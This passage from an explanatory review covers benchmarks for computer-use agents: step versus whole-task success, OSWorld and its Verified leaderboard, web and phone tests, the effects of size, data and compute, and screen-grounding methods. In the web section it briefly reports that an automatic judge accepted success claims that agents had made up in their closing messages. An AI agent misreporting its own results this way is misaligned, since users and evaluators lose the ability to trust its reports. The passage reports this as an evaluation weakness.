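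Hong and colleagues did not report how many whole tasks CogAgent completed, but Deng and colleagues reported this for the language models they tested. The last column below shows what the formula predicts for seven independent steps.

| Model | Test set | Steps right (%) | Whole tasks right (%) | Predicted whole tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | Cross-task | 52.0 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| Flan-T5-XL | Cross-website | 38.9 | 5.1 | 0.1 |
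| Flan-T5-XL | Cross-domain | 39.6 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| Flan-T5-L | Cross-task | 50.3 | 7.1 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4 | Cross-task | 36.2 | 2.0 | 0.1 |

The real rates are low but at least five times the prediction in every row, because errors are not independent. They cluster in the harder tasks. Suppose an agent gets 90% of steps right on half of its tasks and 26.4% on the other half. Its average is 58.2%, the same as CogAgent's, but it would finish about 24% of seven-step tasks, ten times the 2.3% predicted from the average. Differences in length have a similar effect, since an agent is much more likely to complete three steps without an error than twelve.

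CogAgent's whole-task rate on Mind2Web was therefore probably above 2%, although no model in the table came close to finishing most tasks. The rates are based on few completed tasks. GPT-4's 2.0% is one task out of 50. Flan-T5-L completed about 18 of the 252 cross-task tasks and the larger Flan-T5-XL about 13, even though the larger model got more steps right.

An offline whole-task rate still does not reliably predict how often an agent will finish tasks on a working computer. *Web Agents with World Models* (2024) explains that the Mind2Web test supplies the correct history at every step, whereas in a live run one error changes what the agent sees next. Xie and colleagues examined 550 failed runs on OSWorld and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them. Often the agent kept clicking and missing until it ran out of steps, or it opened a window by accident and could not get back.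 A live agent can, however, notice a mistake and correct it.

Agents that are good at single steps do not always finish whole tasks either. *Back to Basics* (2026) describes a web agent trained on short episodes of one or two basic operations. It stopped too early on whole tasks, and its median run on Online-Mind2Web shrank from 100 actions to 14. When it was retrained without the final step that marks an episode as done, it no longer stopped early and typically used its full allowance of 40 actions, but its success rate did not rise. It finished 34.4% of the tasks held back from training, against 39.2% for the version that stopped early, a difference small enough to be chance. MiniWebAgent, the paper's own system, finished 58.1%. Finishing a task also requires putting the steps in a useful order and recognising when the task is complete, which step scores do not measure.

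### OSWorld and its first results

Xie and colleagues set OSWorld's 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. The tasks use a web browser, an email program, a media player, an image editor, a code editor, the three main LibreOffice programs and the system's own tools. A single application is enough for 268 of the tasks, and the other 101 involve several.

The team took many of the requests from forums, tutorials and help sites, and some are as vague as those of real users. In one, a user has closed the slide panel in a presentation and doesn't know how to get it back. In another, a user wants a bill attached to an email but not sent, because the message is unfinished. The team also adapted 84 tasks from earlier benchmarks, including Mind2Web.

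Before each run, the test software downloads the files the task needs, opens programs and arranges the windows, as if a user were already working. In one task, the agent must copy a picture from the desktop to the cursor's position in a document. According to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), the setup script opens the document and presses the down key eight times to put the cursor on the ninth line.

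To check a result, one set of functions collects the evidence, such as a spreadsheet or the browser's settings, and another compares it with the expected result. There are 134 different checking functions. Some look up the right answer during scoring, because figures such as a researcher's citation count change. Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours building the benchmark.

People who had not seen the tasks before completed 72.36% of them. The table shows the success rates, in per cent, of six of the vision-language models or model families that Xie and colleagues tested. Where a family had a separate text-only model, the first column gives that model's score.

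| Model | Accessibility tree only | Screenshot only | Screenshot and tree | Set-of-Marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4V | 12.24 | 5.26 | 12.17 | 11.77 |
| GPT-4o | 11.36 | 5.03 | 11.21 | 4.59 |
| Gemini-Pro and Gemini-Pro-Vision | 2.37 | 5.80 | 3.48 | 1.06 |
| Gemini-Pro-1.5 | 4.81 | 5.40 | 5.10 | 7.79 |
| Claude 3 Opus | – | 2.42 | 4.41 | 6.72 |
| CogAgent | – | 1.11 | 1.32 | 0.99 |

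The best agent was GPT-4 reading the filtered accessibility tree as text, without screenshots. With screenshots alone, no model scored above 6%. Even these figures overstate the models' ability, because 30 of the tasks are infeasible and the correct answer to them is FAIL. A program that answered FAIL to every request would have scored 8.1%.

The models did even worse on tasks that involved several applications, where the highest score was 7.56%. People did as well on these tasks as on the rest.

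Working from screenshots, CogAgent scored 1.11%, equivalent to about four of the 369 tasks. It completed one of the 24 operating-system tasks and scored zero on tasks that used professional software or more than one application. A few months earlier, it had matched 58.2% of the reference steps on Mind2Web.

The gap reflects different test conditions as well as the move from single steps to whole tasks. On OSWorld, CogAgent had neither the fine-tuning nor the shortlist of elements that had helped it on Mind2Web. Most OSWorld tasks take place in desktop programs, whereas CogAgent had learned mainly from web pages and phones. It also had to write Python code with positions in pixels instead of its usual boxes, and the unfamiliar format probably lowered its score.

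CogAgent's problems probably went beyond pointing, though, because it did no better with Set-of-Marks, which removes the need to give positions. Much larger commercial models also failed about 95% of the tasks when they had only screenshots.

### The climb on OSWorld-Verified

In July 2025 XLANG Lab, which maintains OSWorld, released OSWorld-Verified, a version of the benchmark with more than 300 problems fixed. It also began publishing a table of results that its own team had run or checked. The highest score at launch was 60.8%, from CoACT-1, an agentic framework, which is a system that combines several models or tools. General models, which can do more than operate a computer, reached 35% to 44% at best. The lab judged that agents were still well short of human performance on the benchmark.

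Within a year, single models had passed the human score. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* reproduces the maintainers' table as it stood on 7 August 2026. The entries below come from models that worked through the graphical interface, without an accessibility tree or a separate channel for running code, and had a limit of 100 steps.

| Date in the table | Model | Developer | Tasks completed (%) |
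|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 23.0 |
| July 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 35.6 |
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 41.4 |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 62.9 |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 63.3 |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 72.1 |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 73.1 |
| April 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B (specialised) | H Company | 80.4 |
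| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | 80.7 |
| August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 83.4 |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 86.0 |

The rise from 35.6% to 86.0% took about sixteen months, slightly longer than the dates of the results suggest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, five months before the July results, and Anthropic published its own score for Fable 5 in June 2026. Over that time the share of failed tasks fell by more than three quarters, from 64.4% to 14.0%.

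An agent that could never repair a mistake would need to get about 98.5% of its steps right to complete 86% of ten-step tasks. Agents can repair mistakes, so the step accuracy needed for this level of success may be lower, but it must still be far above the step scores of 2023.

Part of the gain since 2024 comes from the larger step budget. Xie and colleagues' first experiments allowed 15 steps, and the maintainers ran several later models at more than one limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9% of the tasks with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. For o3, the figures were 9.1%, 17.2% and 23.0%. With 15 steps, the best score still rose more than threefold, from 12.24% in April 2024 to at least 42.9% in October 2025, although corrections to the tasks make the comparison inexact.

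Allowing more steps does not help every model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 35.8% with 50 steps and 35.6% with 100, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 43.9% to 41.4%. Most entries in the table come from a single run, so a difference of two or three points between models could be due to chance.

Agentic frameworks have also continued to improve. One called Intelligence-Indeed Agent, which can run code as well as click, has the highest score in the table, 90.2%. OSWorld has few tasks left to distinguish the top agents, since one percentage point is fewer than four tasks. XLANG Lab released *OSWorld 2.0* in June 2026, with tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours.

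### Scores that developers report themselves

Companies usually publish their own OSWorld-Verified score when they release a model. The most prominent example is GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, it completed 75.0% of the tasks, compared with 47.3% for GPT-5.2 and 72.4% for humans. The August table from the benchmark's maintainers does not include GPT-5.4.

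In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that another model, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 74.0% with an option that kept screenshots at their original resolution. It had earlier reported 64.7% for the same model without that option.

Steel.dev keeps a list of published scores, most of them from developers, last updated on 11 October 2026. If a model is in both this list and the maintainers' table, its two scores can be compared.

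| Model | Maintainers' table (%) | Developer's figure (%) | Developer's conditions, where given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9 | 61.4 | Average of four runs |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.3 | 63.3 | Actions in the graphical interface only |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1 | 78.5 | Anthropic's revised harness |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.0 | 85.0 | Average of five runs, revised harness |
| GPT-5.4 | no entry | 75.0 | |
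| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi) | no entry | 82.0 | |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | no entry | 86.1 | |

Three of the four pairs of scores agree to within 1.5 points. The exception is Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 6.4 points higher in Anthropic's own test. Steel.dev notes that Anthropic's revised harness corrected the screen-zoom tool and changed the limit on how much the model may write per turn. The 6.4-point difference is as large as the gap between Sonnet 4.6 and some of its rivals, so a ranking that mixes the two kinds of score is unreliable.

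Developers sometimes report scores well above those in the maintainers' table. In October 2025 a start-up, TheAGI Company, reported 76.26% for its system OSAgent, which it had trained on OSWorld's virtual machines. The best single model in the maintainers' table that month scored 62.9%.

Alibaba's August 2026 score of 86.1% for Qwen3.8-Max is the highest developer-reported score in the list, but Fable 5's is practically the same. Neither list includes the newest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, so the best score may well have changed again. The latest Kimi model with a score is K2.6, at 73.1%.

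### Phones

Whole-task success on phones is even harder to estimate from single actions, because the offline score itself is uncertain. CogAgent matched 76.88% of the recorded actions in AITW, which would imply 27% success on five-action tasks if errors were independent. A hand check by Hong and colleagues suggested that about 87% of its actions were sensible, which would raise the estimate to 50%, almost double.

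AndroidWorld avoids the problem by checking the phone's state. *Windows Agent Arena* (2024), a benchmark for Windows computers, credits AndroidWorld and OSWorld as the first tests to put agents in a real mobile and a real desktop operating system. The best agent in the 2024 paper that introduced AndroidWorld finished 30.6% of the benchmark's 116 tasks. That is well above the 12.24% on OSWorld in the same year, but the two sets of tasks differ too much for the gap to show that phones are easier.

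Later progress on phones is much less well documented than progress on desktops. Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards* tracks six benchmarks for web and computer agents, none of which tests phone use. OpenAI's launch scores for GPT-5.4 likewise cover desktop and browser use. The rapid rise in OSWorld-Verified scores is therefore weak evidence of how reliably the same models would operate a phone, where the agent has a small screen and relies on gestures.

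### The web

By early 2025, several developers, including OpenAI, had reported success rates near 90% on WebVoyager, the main benchmark for web agents, which tests them on live public websites. Xue and colleagues concluded that the benchmark was too easy. It covers only 15 websites, and a language model generated many of its tasks.

A deliberately crude agent solved 51 of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks by writing one Google query, opening one of the results and looking for the answer there. The automatic judge was also too lenient, since it relied partly on the agent's closing message and accepted some claims that the agent had made up.

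The replacement, Online-Mind2Web, started from the original Mind2Web tasks. Two years after that dataset appeared, 47% of a sample of 650 tasks no longer worked or had outdated recorded solutions. The final set combines retained tasks, rewritten tasks and 75 new ones for busy websites. The crude search agent solved 22% of a sample of 100 tasks from the final set.

Xue and colleagues then ran six agents, giving each the website's address and telling it not to use Google. At least two people judged every run.

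| Agent | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 61.3 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3 |
| SeeAct | 30.7 |
| Browser Use | 30.0 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0 |
| Agent-E | 28.0 |

Browser Use had reported close to 90% on WebVoyager, about three times its score on the new test. Three of the newer agents did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024.

Success rates also fell as tasks got longer, as compounding errors would suggest. Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 90.4% of the tasks that a person can do in five steps or fewer, and Operator completed 83.1%. The six agents' average success rate was 31.6 percentage points lower on tasks of six to ten steps than on these short tasks, and another 15.4 points lower on longer ones.

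An independent group got lower figures later that year. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 22 evaluations on the same 300 tasks, using two harnesses and 12 language models. The best combination, SeeAct with GPT-5, completed 42.3% of the tasks and cost $171 for the whole test. Browser Use with Claude Sonnet 4 completed 40.0% and cost $1,577.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 38.3% in the Browser Use harness, while Anthropic's agent, built on the same model, scored 56.3% in a test by Xue and colleagues. The harness probably explains much of the difference, although the two groups may also have judged the runs differently.

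Scores rose steeply in 2026. OpenAI reports 92.8% for GPT-5.4 working from screenshots alone, compared with 70.9% for the agent mode of its Atlas browser. The agent Hark ranked first among human-judged results in Yutori's August 2026 overview, with 97.7%.

These scores depend partly on the judge. When Xue and colleagues used GPT-4o as an automatic judge, Operator scored 71.8%, more than ten points above the 61.3% it got from human judges. With a newer model as judge, it scored 58.3%, three points below the human result. A ten-point error is too small to explain the rise from 61.3% to above 90%, but it is larger than the gap between GPT-5.4 and Hark. At 97.7%, an agent fails only about seven of the 300 tasks, so Online-Mind2Web has almost no room left to measure further progress.

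## Do larger models do better?

CogAgent beat a language model nearly four times its size on Mind2Web, but live benchmarks are a better test of whether size matters. Developers can scale up an agent by giving the model more parameters, training it on more data, or letting it do more computation during a task. Larger models usually score higher than smaller ones from the same family, but across families, differences in training often matter more than even a tenfold difference in size.

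### Parameters within one family

A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, so "7B" means 7 billion parameters. The fairest way to test the effect of size is to compare models with the same developer, training method and step limit. The table gives task success rates on OSWorld-Verified in per cent. Most are from the maintainers' table, which Yutori reproduces.

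| Family | Step budget | 7B or 8B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA | 100 | 26.6 | 34.8 | 45.0 |
| DeepMiner-Mano | 100 | 40.1 | – | 53.9 |
| EvoCUA | 50 | 46.1 | 56.7 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking | 100 | 30.6 | 41.0 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 100 | – | 3.9 | 5.0 |

The larger model scores higher in every row, but other things changed along with size. In *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built their three models from Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, and trained them largely on recordings of people using their own computers. The 32B model was trained on about 95 billion tokens and the 72B model on about 266 billion. The 72B model's training also included 8,000 runs by a stronger agent that paired OpenAI's o3 with a grounding model. Each doubling in size added about 4 points between 7B and 32B, and about 9 points between 32B and 72B. The extra training probably explains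 part of the larger gain between 32B and 72B.

*EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, gives a cleaner comparison because it applies one training method to both the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL-Thinking, the successor to Qwen2.5-VL. This training added between 15 and 16 points at either size, and the 32B model led by 10.4 points before it and 10.6 points after. The comparison is not perfect, because each model learned partly from its own attempts and the original models were allowed twice as many steps as the trained ones.

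Training mattered at least as much as size for Mininglamp's DeepMiner-Mano. According to the *Mano Technical Report* (2025), successive stages of training raised the 7B model's score from 25.1% to 41.6%, a gain of 16.5 points. The 72B model scored 12 to 14 points higher than the fully trained 7B model, depending on whether the developer or the benchmark's maintainers ran the test.

The Qwen2.5-VL pair is very weak evidence on whether larger models do better, because the 1.1-point gap between them amounts to about four tasks and each score comes from a single run. Both models also scored below the 8.1% that a program answering FAIL to every request would have earned on the original OSWorld.

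*ScaleCUA* (2025) extends the comparison to other devices. Its three models are also based on Qwen2.5-VL, and they were allowed up to 50 steps per task on every benchmark except AndroidWorld, which has its own limits.

| Benchmark | Device | 3B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Linux desktop | 12.4 | 15.0 | 17.7 |
| Windows Agent Arena | Windows desktop | 15.2 | 20.7 | 24.2 |
| MacOSArena | Mac desktop | 1.4 | 4.3 | 7.1 |
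| AndroidWorld | Phone | 23.7 | 27.2 | 30.6 |
| WebArena-Lite-v2 | Web browser | 33.1 | 37.7 | 47.4 |

A model about ten times as large scored 5 to 14 points higher, depending on the benchmark. But the team also trained larger models on a greater share of general data, such as ordinary questions about pictures, reasoning that they can retain more. The share was 25% for the 3B model, 50% for 7B and 75% for 32B. In a separate experiment, more general data lowered scores on GUI tests. If that also holds for the larger models, the table understates the benefit of size.

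### When size does not decide

Across model families or generations, smaller models often match or beat larger ones. UI-TARS-72B-DPO, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, completed 27.1% of the OSWorld-Verified tasks within 100 steps. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a later version with a tenth of the parameters, completed 27.4%. The 7B score is the average of two runs that differed by a few points, so the two models are level. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking scored 30.6%, about six times the score of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an older model with nine times as many parameters.

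Models of the same size can also score very differently. OpenCUA-32B and ScaleCUA-32B both started from Qwen2.5-VL-32B, but with 50 steps, OpenCUA-32B finished 34.1% of the tasks and ScaleCUA-32B finished 17.7%. The difference came from the two teams' data and training methods.

"Size" is itself ambiguous for many recent models. In a dense model, every token passes through all the weights. A mixture-of-experts model replaces part of each layer with many parallel networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Such a model has two sizes. The total parameters determine how much memory it takes up and, roughly, how much it can store. The active parameters are those that work on any one token, and they determine most of the computation. (CogVLM's visual expert is a simpler device: every image token uses it, so there is nothing to route.)

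Model names often give both total and active parameter counts. Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters in total and 22 billion active. It scored 38.1% on OSWorld-Verified, slightly below the 41.0% of the dense 32B model from the same family. The 32B model has fewer total parameters but more active ones, so it does more computation per token.

Wang and colleagues made a closer comparison by training Kimi-VL-A3B and Qwen2-VL on the same recordings. Kimi-VL-A3B has 16 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active, while Qwen2-VL is a dense model with 7 billion. With 50 steps, Kimi-VL-A3B finished 19.9% of the tasks and Qwen2-VL finished 20.6%. With 100 steps, the gap widened, and they finished 17.7% and 23.1%, respectively.

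In April 2026, Holo3-35B-A3B, from the French start-up H Company, outscored Moonshot AI's far larger Kimi K2.6 on OSWorld-Verified. Holo3 has 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. It completed 80.4% of the tasks, averaged over two runs, while Kimi K2.6 completed 73.1% in one run. The gap of 7.3 points is about 27 tasks, more than three times the spread between Holo3's runs. Specialised training may explain the gap, because H Company trained Holo3 mainly for computer use, whereas Kimi K2.6 is a general model.

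This kind of analysis does not extend to the top of the table, because Anthropic does not publish the sizes of its models. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of Claude Fable 5's 86.0% comes from its size. Successive Claude models also differ in release date, training data and methods, and the rise in their scores reflects all of these.

### More training data

In *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents*, Li, Bishop and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much human data an agent would need. Over a year, 20 annotators recorded 15,283 tasks in 833 Android apps. For each task they wrote the overall goal, such as setting an alarm for Saturday mornings, and a short instruction before every action, such as "set the hours to 6". The team could then test two abilities separately. An agent given only the goal (a high-level instruction) has to work out the next action, while one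 also given the short instruction (a low-level one) mostly has to find the right element.

The team fine-tuned PaLM 2S, a Google language model that read each screen as text from the accessibility tree, on between 5 and 13,604 demonstrations. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They then measured step accuracy on tasks similar to the training data and on three test sets that covered new apps, new kinds of task and new categories of app. The "new" columns in the table average those three test sets.

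| Demonstrations | High-level, similar tasks | High-level, new tasks | Low-level, similar tasks | Low-level, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26.9 | 25.7 | 55.7 | 56.6 |
| 100 | 43.3 | 42.3 | 58.6 | 62.1 |
| 1,000 | 57.6 | 51.0 | 72.3 | 70.5 |
| 10,000 | 69.6 | 57.8 | 81.9 | 75.8 |
| 13,604 | 70.8 | 58.5 | 83.2 | 77.5 |

Accuracy rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the number of demonstrations, $N$:

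$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10} N$$

For high-level instructions on similar tasks, $b$ is about 13, so ten times as much data adds about 13 points. On new tasks it adds about 10 points.

Li and colleagues extended these lines to estimate how many demonstrations a dependable agent would need. Because errors compound, an agent must get 99% of steps right to finish 95% of five-step tasks. They estimated that this would require 2 million demonstrations for tasks similar to the training data and 150 million for new ones. At their project's pace, collecting these would take about 130 years and nearly 10,000 years, respectively. They concluded that fine-tuning on demonstrations might not be enough for unfamiliar tasks.

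The lower estimate is a rough guide, and the higher one is much less reliable because it extends the line to 11,000 times the data the team had. The calculation also assumes that an agent can never recover from a mistake. The line reflects more than the increase in data, because the team also trained more added weights when they used 1,000 or more demonstrations. With the smaller number of added weights throughout, accuracy on similar high-level tasks reached 65.5% instead of 70.8%. Li and colleagues tested only one model, and they expected the general pattern, but not the exact figures, to hold for others.

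Later teams also found that more data helps, but that its content matters. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B on 7,000 recordings from Ubuntu, the Linux system that OSWorld uses, and it completed 9.8% of OSWorld's tasks. Adding 3,000 more Ubuntu recordings and 17,000 from Windows and Mac computers raised this to 18.5%. When they trained on 27,000 recordings with only screenshots and actions, the agent completed 4.4%. For the two higher scores, they used recordings to which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had added written reasoning for each step, including comments on earlier mistakes.

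*ScaleCUA* also found roughly logarithmic gains, with most benchmarks levelling off after about 75% of its data. The exception was the web benchmark, which kept improving almost in proportion to the data. Grounding needed less data, and half was enough for a competitive score on ScreenSpot-Pro. In *GUI-AIMA*, Zhou, Lai and colleagues (2025) reached 61.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro with a 3B model trained on 509,000 samples, compared with 59.2% for ScaleCUA-32B, whose dataset has 17.1 million grounding annotations.

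Human recordings are no longer the only source of training data. For EvoCUA, a VLM wrote each task along with a program to check the result, and agents attempted the tasks in virtual machines. The team kept the successful attempts and broke them into single steps. In one experiment, they trained OpenCUA-72B on increasing amounts of this data.

| Training samples | Gain over the starting model (points) |
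|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2.6 |
| 226,000 | 6.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 8.1 |

The elevenfold increase to 226,000 samples added 4.2 points, and a further increase of more than fourfold, to a million, added 1.3. The second gain is smaller than a logarithmic trend would predict. The three rounds did not all start from the same version of the model, so the curve is only approximate. Xue, Peng and colleagues suggest that redundant steps in the data do more harm as a model improves, and that cleaner data would let the gains continue.

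*HyMobileAgent* (2026), a paper on a phone agent, describes the same general shift from manual annotation to mixed data sources that a program can check. It treats the choice between model size and data as an open empirical question. Li and colleagues' estimate of 150 million demonstrations would apply only if people had to record them all and the agent could learn only by imitation.

### More computation while acting

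The simplest way to let an agent compute more is to allow it more steps. The table shows how this affected OSWorld-Verified scores (in per cent) in the maintainers' tests.

| Model | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9 | 58.1 | 62.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2 | 43.9 | 41.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.1 | 35.8 | 35.6 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 17.2 | 23.0 |
| OpenCUA-72B | 39.0 | 44.9 | 45.0 |
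| OpenCUA-32B | 29.7 | 34.1 | 34.8 |
| OpenCUA-7B | 24.3 | 28.2 | 26.6 |

Most of the gain comes between 15 and 50 steps, and only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3 gained more than a point between 50 and 100. Raising the step limit makes no difference on tasks where the agent has already stopped. Wang and colleagues explain that most OSWorld tasks need more than 15 actions but fewer than 50, and that agents often waste extra steps by repeating actions or failing to notice mistakes.

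Training also affects how well an agent uses additional steps. EvoCUA-32B gained 16.25 points between 15 and 50 steps and improved more slowly after that, which its developers attribute to having few training runs longer than 50 steps. Larger models may use additional steps slightly better. Between 15 and 50 steps, the three OpenCUA models gained 3.9, 4.4 and 5.9 points, from smallest to largest.

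Some scores fall when the budget rises, as with Claude Sonnet 4. An agent that has finished a task but doesn't stop could undo its work in the extra steps. Chance is another possible cause. Wang and colleagues found that small differences such as the system date could change the outcome of a task, even when the model always chose its most likely output.

An agent can also use more computation on each step by writing out its reasoning before it acts. This raised *ScaleCUA*'s success rates by 1.4 to 8.2 points but slowed its responses. But longer reasoning is not always better. One of the OpenCUA models completed 16.9% of OSWorld tasks when it wrote only a short description of each action, 18.5% when it also wrote its thoughts, and 17.6% when it first described the screen as well. Wang and colleagues found that the screen descriptions often included irrelevant elements, which could mislead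 the model.

A third use of computation is to try the same task several times. OpenCUA-72B solved 45.0% of the tasks on average in one attempt, and 53.2% in at least one of three. If the attempts were independent, with a success rate $p$, the share solved at least once in $n$ attempts would be

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

which gives 83% for $p = 0.45$ and $n = 3$. The actual figure is much lower because the agent tends to fail the same tasks each time.

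With three attempts per task, OpenCUA-32B scored 45.6%, about the same as the 72B model with one. But this score relies on the benchmark's checker to identify the successful attempt, and a system in real use has to choose between its attempts without one. Agent S3, a framework from Simular that uses GPT-5, averaged 62.6% with one attempt per task and scored 69.9% with ten, a gain of about 7 points for roughly ten times the computation.

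## How well do agents read a screen and point at the right place?

Finding a described element on the screen is one part of an agent's work that is easy to test alone. Inaccurate clicks were common in the failed runs of the first OSWorld experiments. Developers have since given models higher-resolution images, let them look at the screen twice, and changed the way they output positions. By September 2026, the best model hit 92.7% of the targets on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 7.7% for CogAgent.

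### Small targets on large screens

Professional software is a hard test even for CogAgent, which views screens at high resolution. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot, from 23 programs such as Photoshop, AutoCAD and MATLAB across three operating systems. People with at least five years' experience of a program captured the screens during their normal work, drew a box around one element and wrote an instruction for it. The team favoured screens larger than 1,920 × 1,080 and switched off display scaling, which enlarges buttons on high-resolution monitors. A model succeeds if its point falls inside the box.

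The average target covers 0.07% of the screenshot, compared with 2.01% in ScreenSpot, an older test that used cropped screens. In CogAgent's 1,120-pixel-square copy of the screenshot, 0.07% is an area about 30 pixels square, or four to five patches. The best of the eleven models tested hit fewer than one target in five. The table shows the percentage of targets that each of five models hit.

| Model | Labelled targets | Icons without text | All |
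|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas-7B | 28.1 | 4.0 | 18.9 |
| UGround (7B) | 25.0 | 2.8 | 16.5 |
| CogAgent (18B) | 12.0 | 0.8 | 7.7 |
| ShowUI (2B) | 10.8 | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

ShowUI matched CogAgent with a ninth as many parameters. Every model did much worse on icons. Li, Meng and colleagues point out that professional programs are designed for users who already know their icons, and that these icons rarely appear in the web data used to train many models.

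### More pixels or a second look

Many later models have no fixed input size. Qwen2-VL and its successors process an image at or near its original resolution, so larger images produce more tokens. In Qwen2.5-VL each token covers 28 × 28 pixels, so a 1,920 × 1,080 screenshot produces about 2,600 tokens and a 3,840 × 2,160 one about 10,600. InternVL3.5 cuts large images into tiles. Both designs keep small details but lengthen the token sequence, which CogAgent avoided with its cross-attention module. Zhou and colleagues note that limited GPU memory usually forces developers to shrink very large screenshots anyway.

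Native resolution does not teach a model what the controls are. Qwen2-VL-7B scored only 1.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro, well below CogAgent.

Cropping is a way to magnify that takes less computation. In a method called ReGround, Li, Meng and colleagues ran OS-Atlas-7B on the whole screenshot, cut out a 1,024 × 1,024 region around its first guess, and ran it again on the crop. Its score rose from 18.9% to 40.2% without further training. A 512-pixel crop gave only 25.1%, probably because it left out too much context.

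The second look cannot help if the first guess is far from the target. When asked to delete a file, OS-Atlas first pointed at a code editor in the background, so the crop never showed the file manager. The team's other method, ScreenSeekeR, has GPT-4o propose likely areas and neighbouring elements, such as a "new" button that probably sits beside "delete". OS-Atlas then searches those areas in turn. This raised the score to 48.1%. GPT-4o alone hit 0.8% of the targets, as it could work out roughly where a button should be but could not give its exact position.

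A model can also learn to focus on smaller and smaller regions of the screen. *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) describes a model trained to do this with only 18,500 samples. The training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 26.8% to 38.7%. UI-TARS-1.5-7B reached 52.8% after training, but its gain is uncertain because other papers report its original score as either 42.0% or 49.6%.

### Writing a position as text

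GTA1-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained further in pointing, writes the position of its target as text, as most GUI agents do. Suppose the instruction is to mute the second audio track in a video editor, and the center of the mute button is at x = 1,840, y = 612. Given the screenshot and the instruction, the model writes the answer one character at a time: 1, 8, 4, 0, a comma, 6, 1, 2.

Learning to write screen positions as digits is awkward because ordinary training compares the model's digits with the recorded ones. If the recorded coordinate is 1,840, then 1,843 and 2,840 each have one wrong digit, but the first still puts the click on the button and the second puts it a thousand pixels away. With reinforcement learning, the model can instead try several answers, and training strengthens those that hit the target.

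GTA1-7B, trained with reinforcement learning, scored 50.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro, against 26.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The 23.3-point gain reflects its training data as well as the reinforcement learning.

### Choosing a region by attention

GUI-AIMA-3B, the small model from Zhou and colleagues, writes no coordinates. It takes the position from its attention weights.

The model receives the image patches, then the instruction, then a special anchor token. A token can attend only to what comes before it, so the anchor comes last and can draw on both the image and the instruction. Each attention head in each layer gives the anchor a weight for every 28 × 28 patch. The model combines these into one score per patch:

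$$\hat{a}_j \propto \sum_{l,h} w_{l,h}\, A^{l,h}_{j}$$

Here $A^{l,h}_{j}$ is the anchor's attention to patch $j$ in head $h$ of layer $l$, and $w_{l,h}$ is the weight of that head. Many heads have little to do with locating things, so the method weights them. It finds the instruction token whose hidden state is most similar to the image patches overall, then gives more weight to heads in which that token attends strongly to the image. Keeping only the top 30% of heads by this measure hardly changed accuracy (53.5% against 53.8%). With only the bottom 30%, accuracy fell to 38.1%.

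During training, each patch has a target value:

$$p_j \propto \mathrm{IoU}(v_j, b)\cdot \mathcal{N}(\mu_j;\, \mu_b, \Sigma_b)$$

The first factor measures how much patch $v_j$ overlaps the correct box $b$, and the second is a bell curve that peaks at the centre of the box. Training pushes the scores $\hat{a}_j$ towards these values, so the model learns to attend to the middle of the element without producing digits as an intermediate step.

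GUI-AIMA takes the click point from the high-scoring patches. For a large screenshot, it can then crop a 616-pixel region around that point, double the region's size and repeat the process. Its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, scored 16.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro, while GUI-AIMA scored 53.8% with one pass and 61.5% with two.

It was also faster than a model that wrote coordinates, taking 0.78 seconds for one look and 1.02 for two, while that model took 1.14 seconds for a single look.

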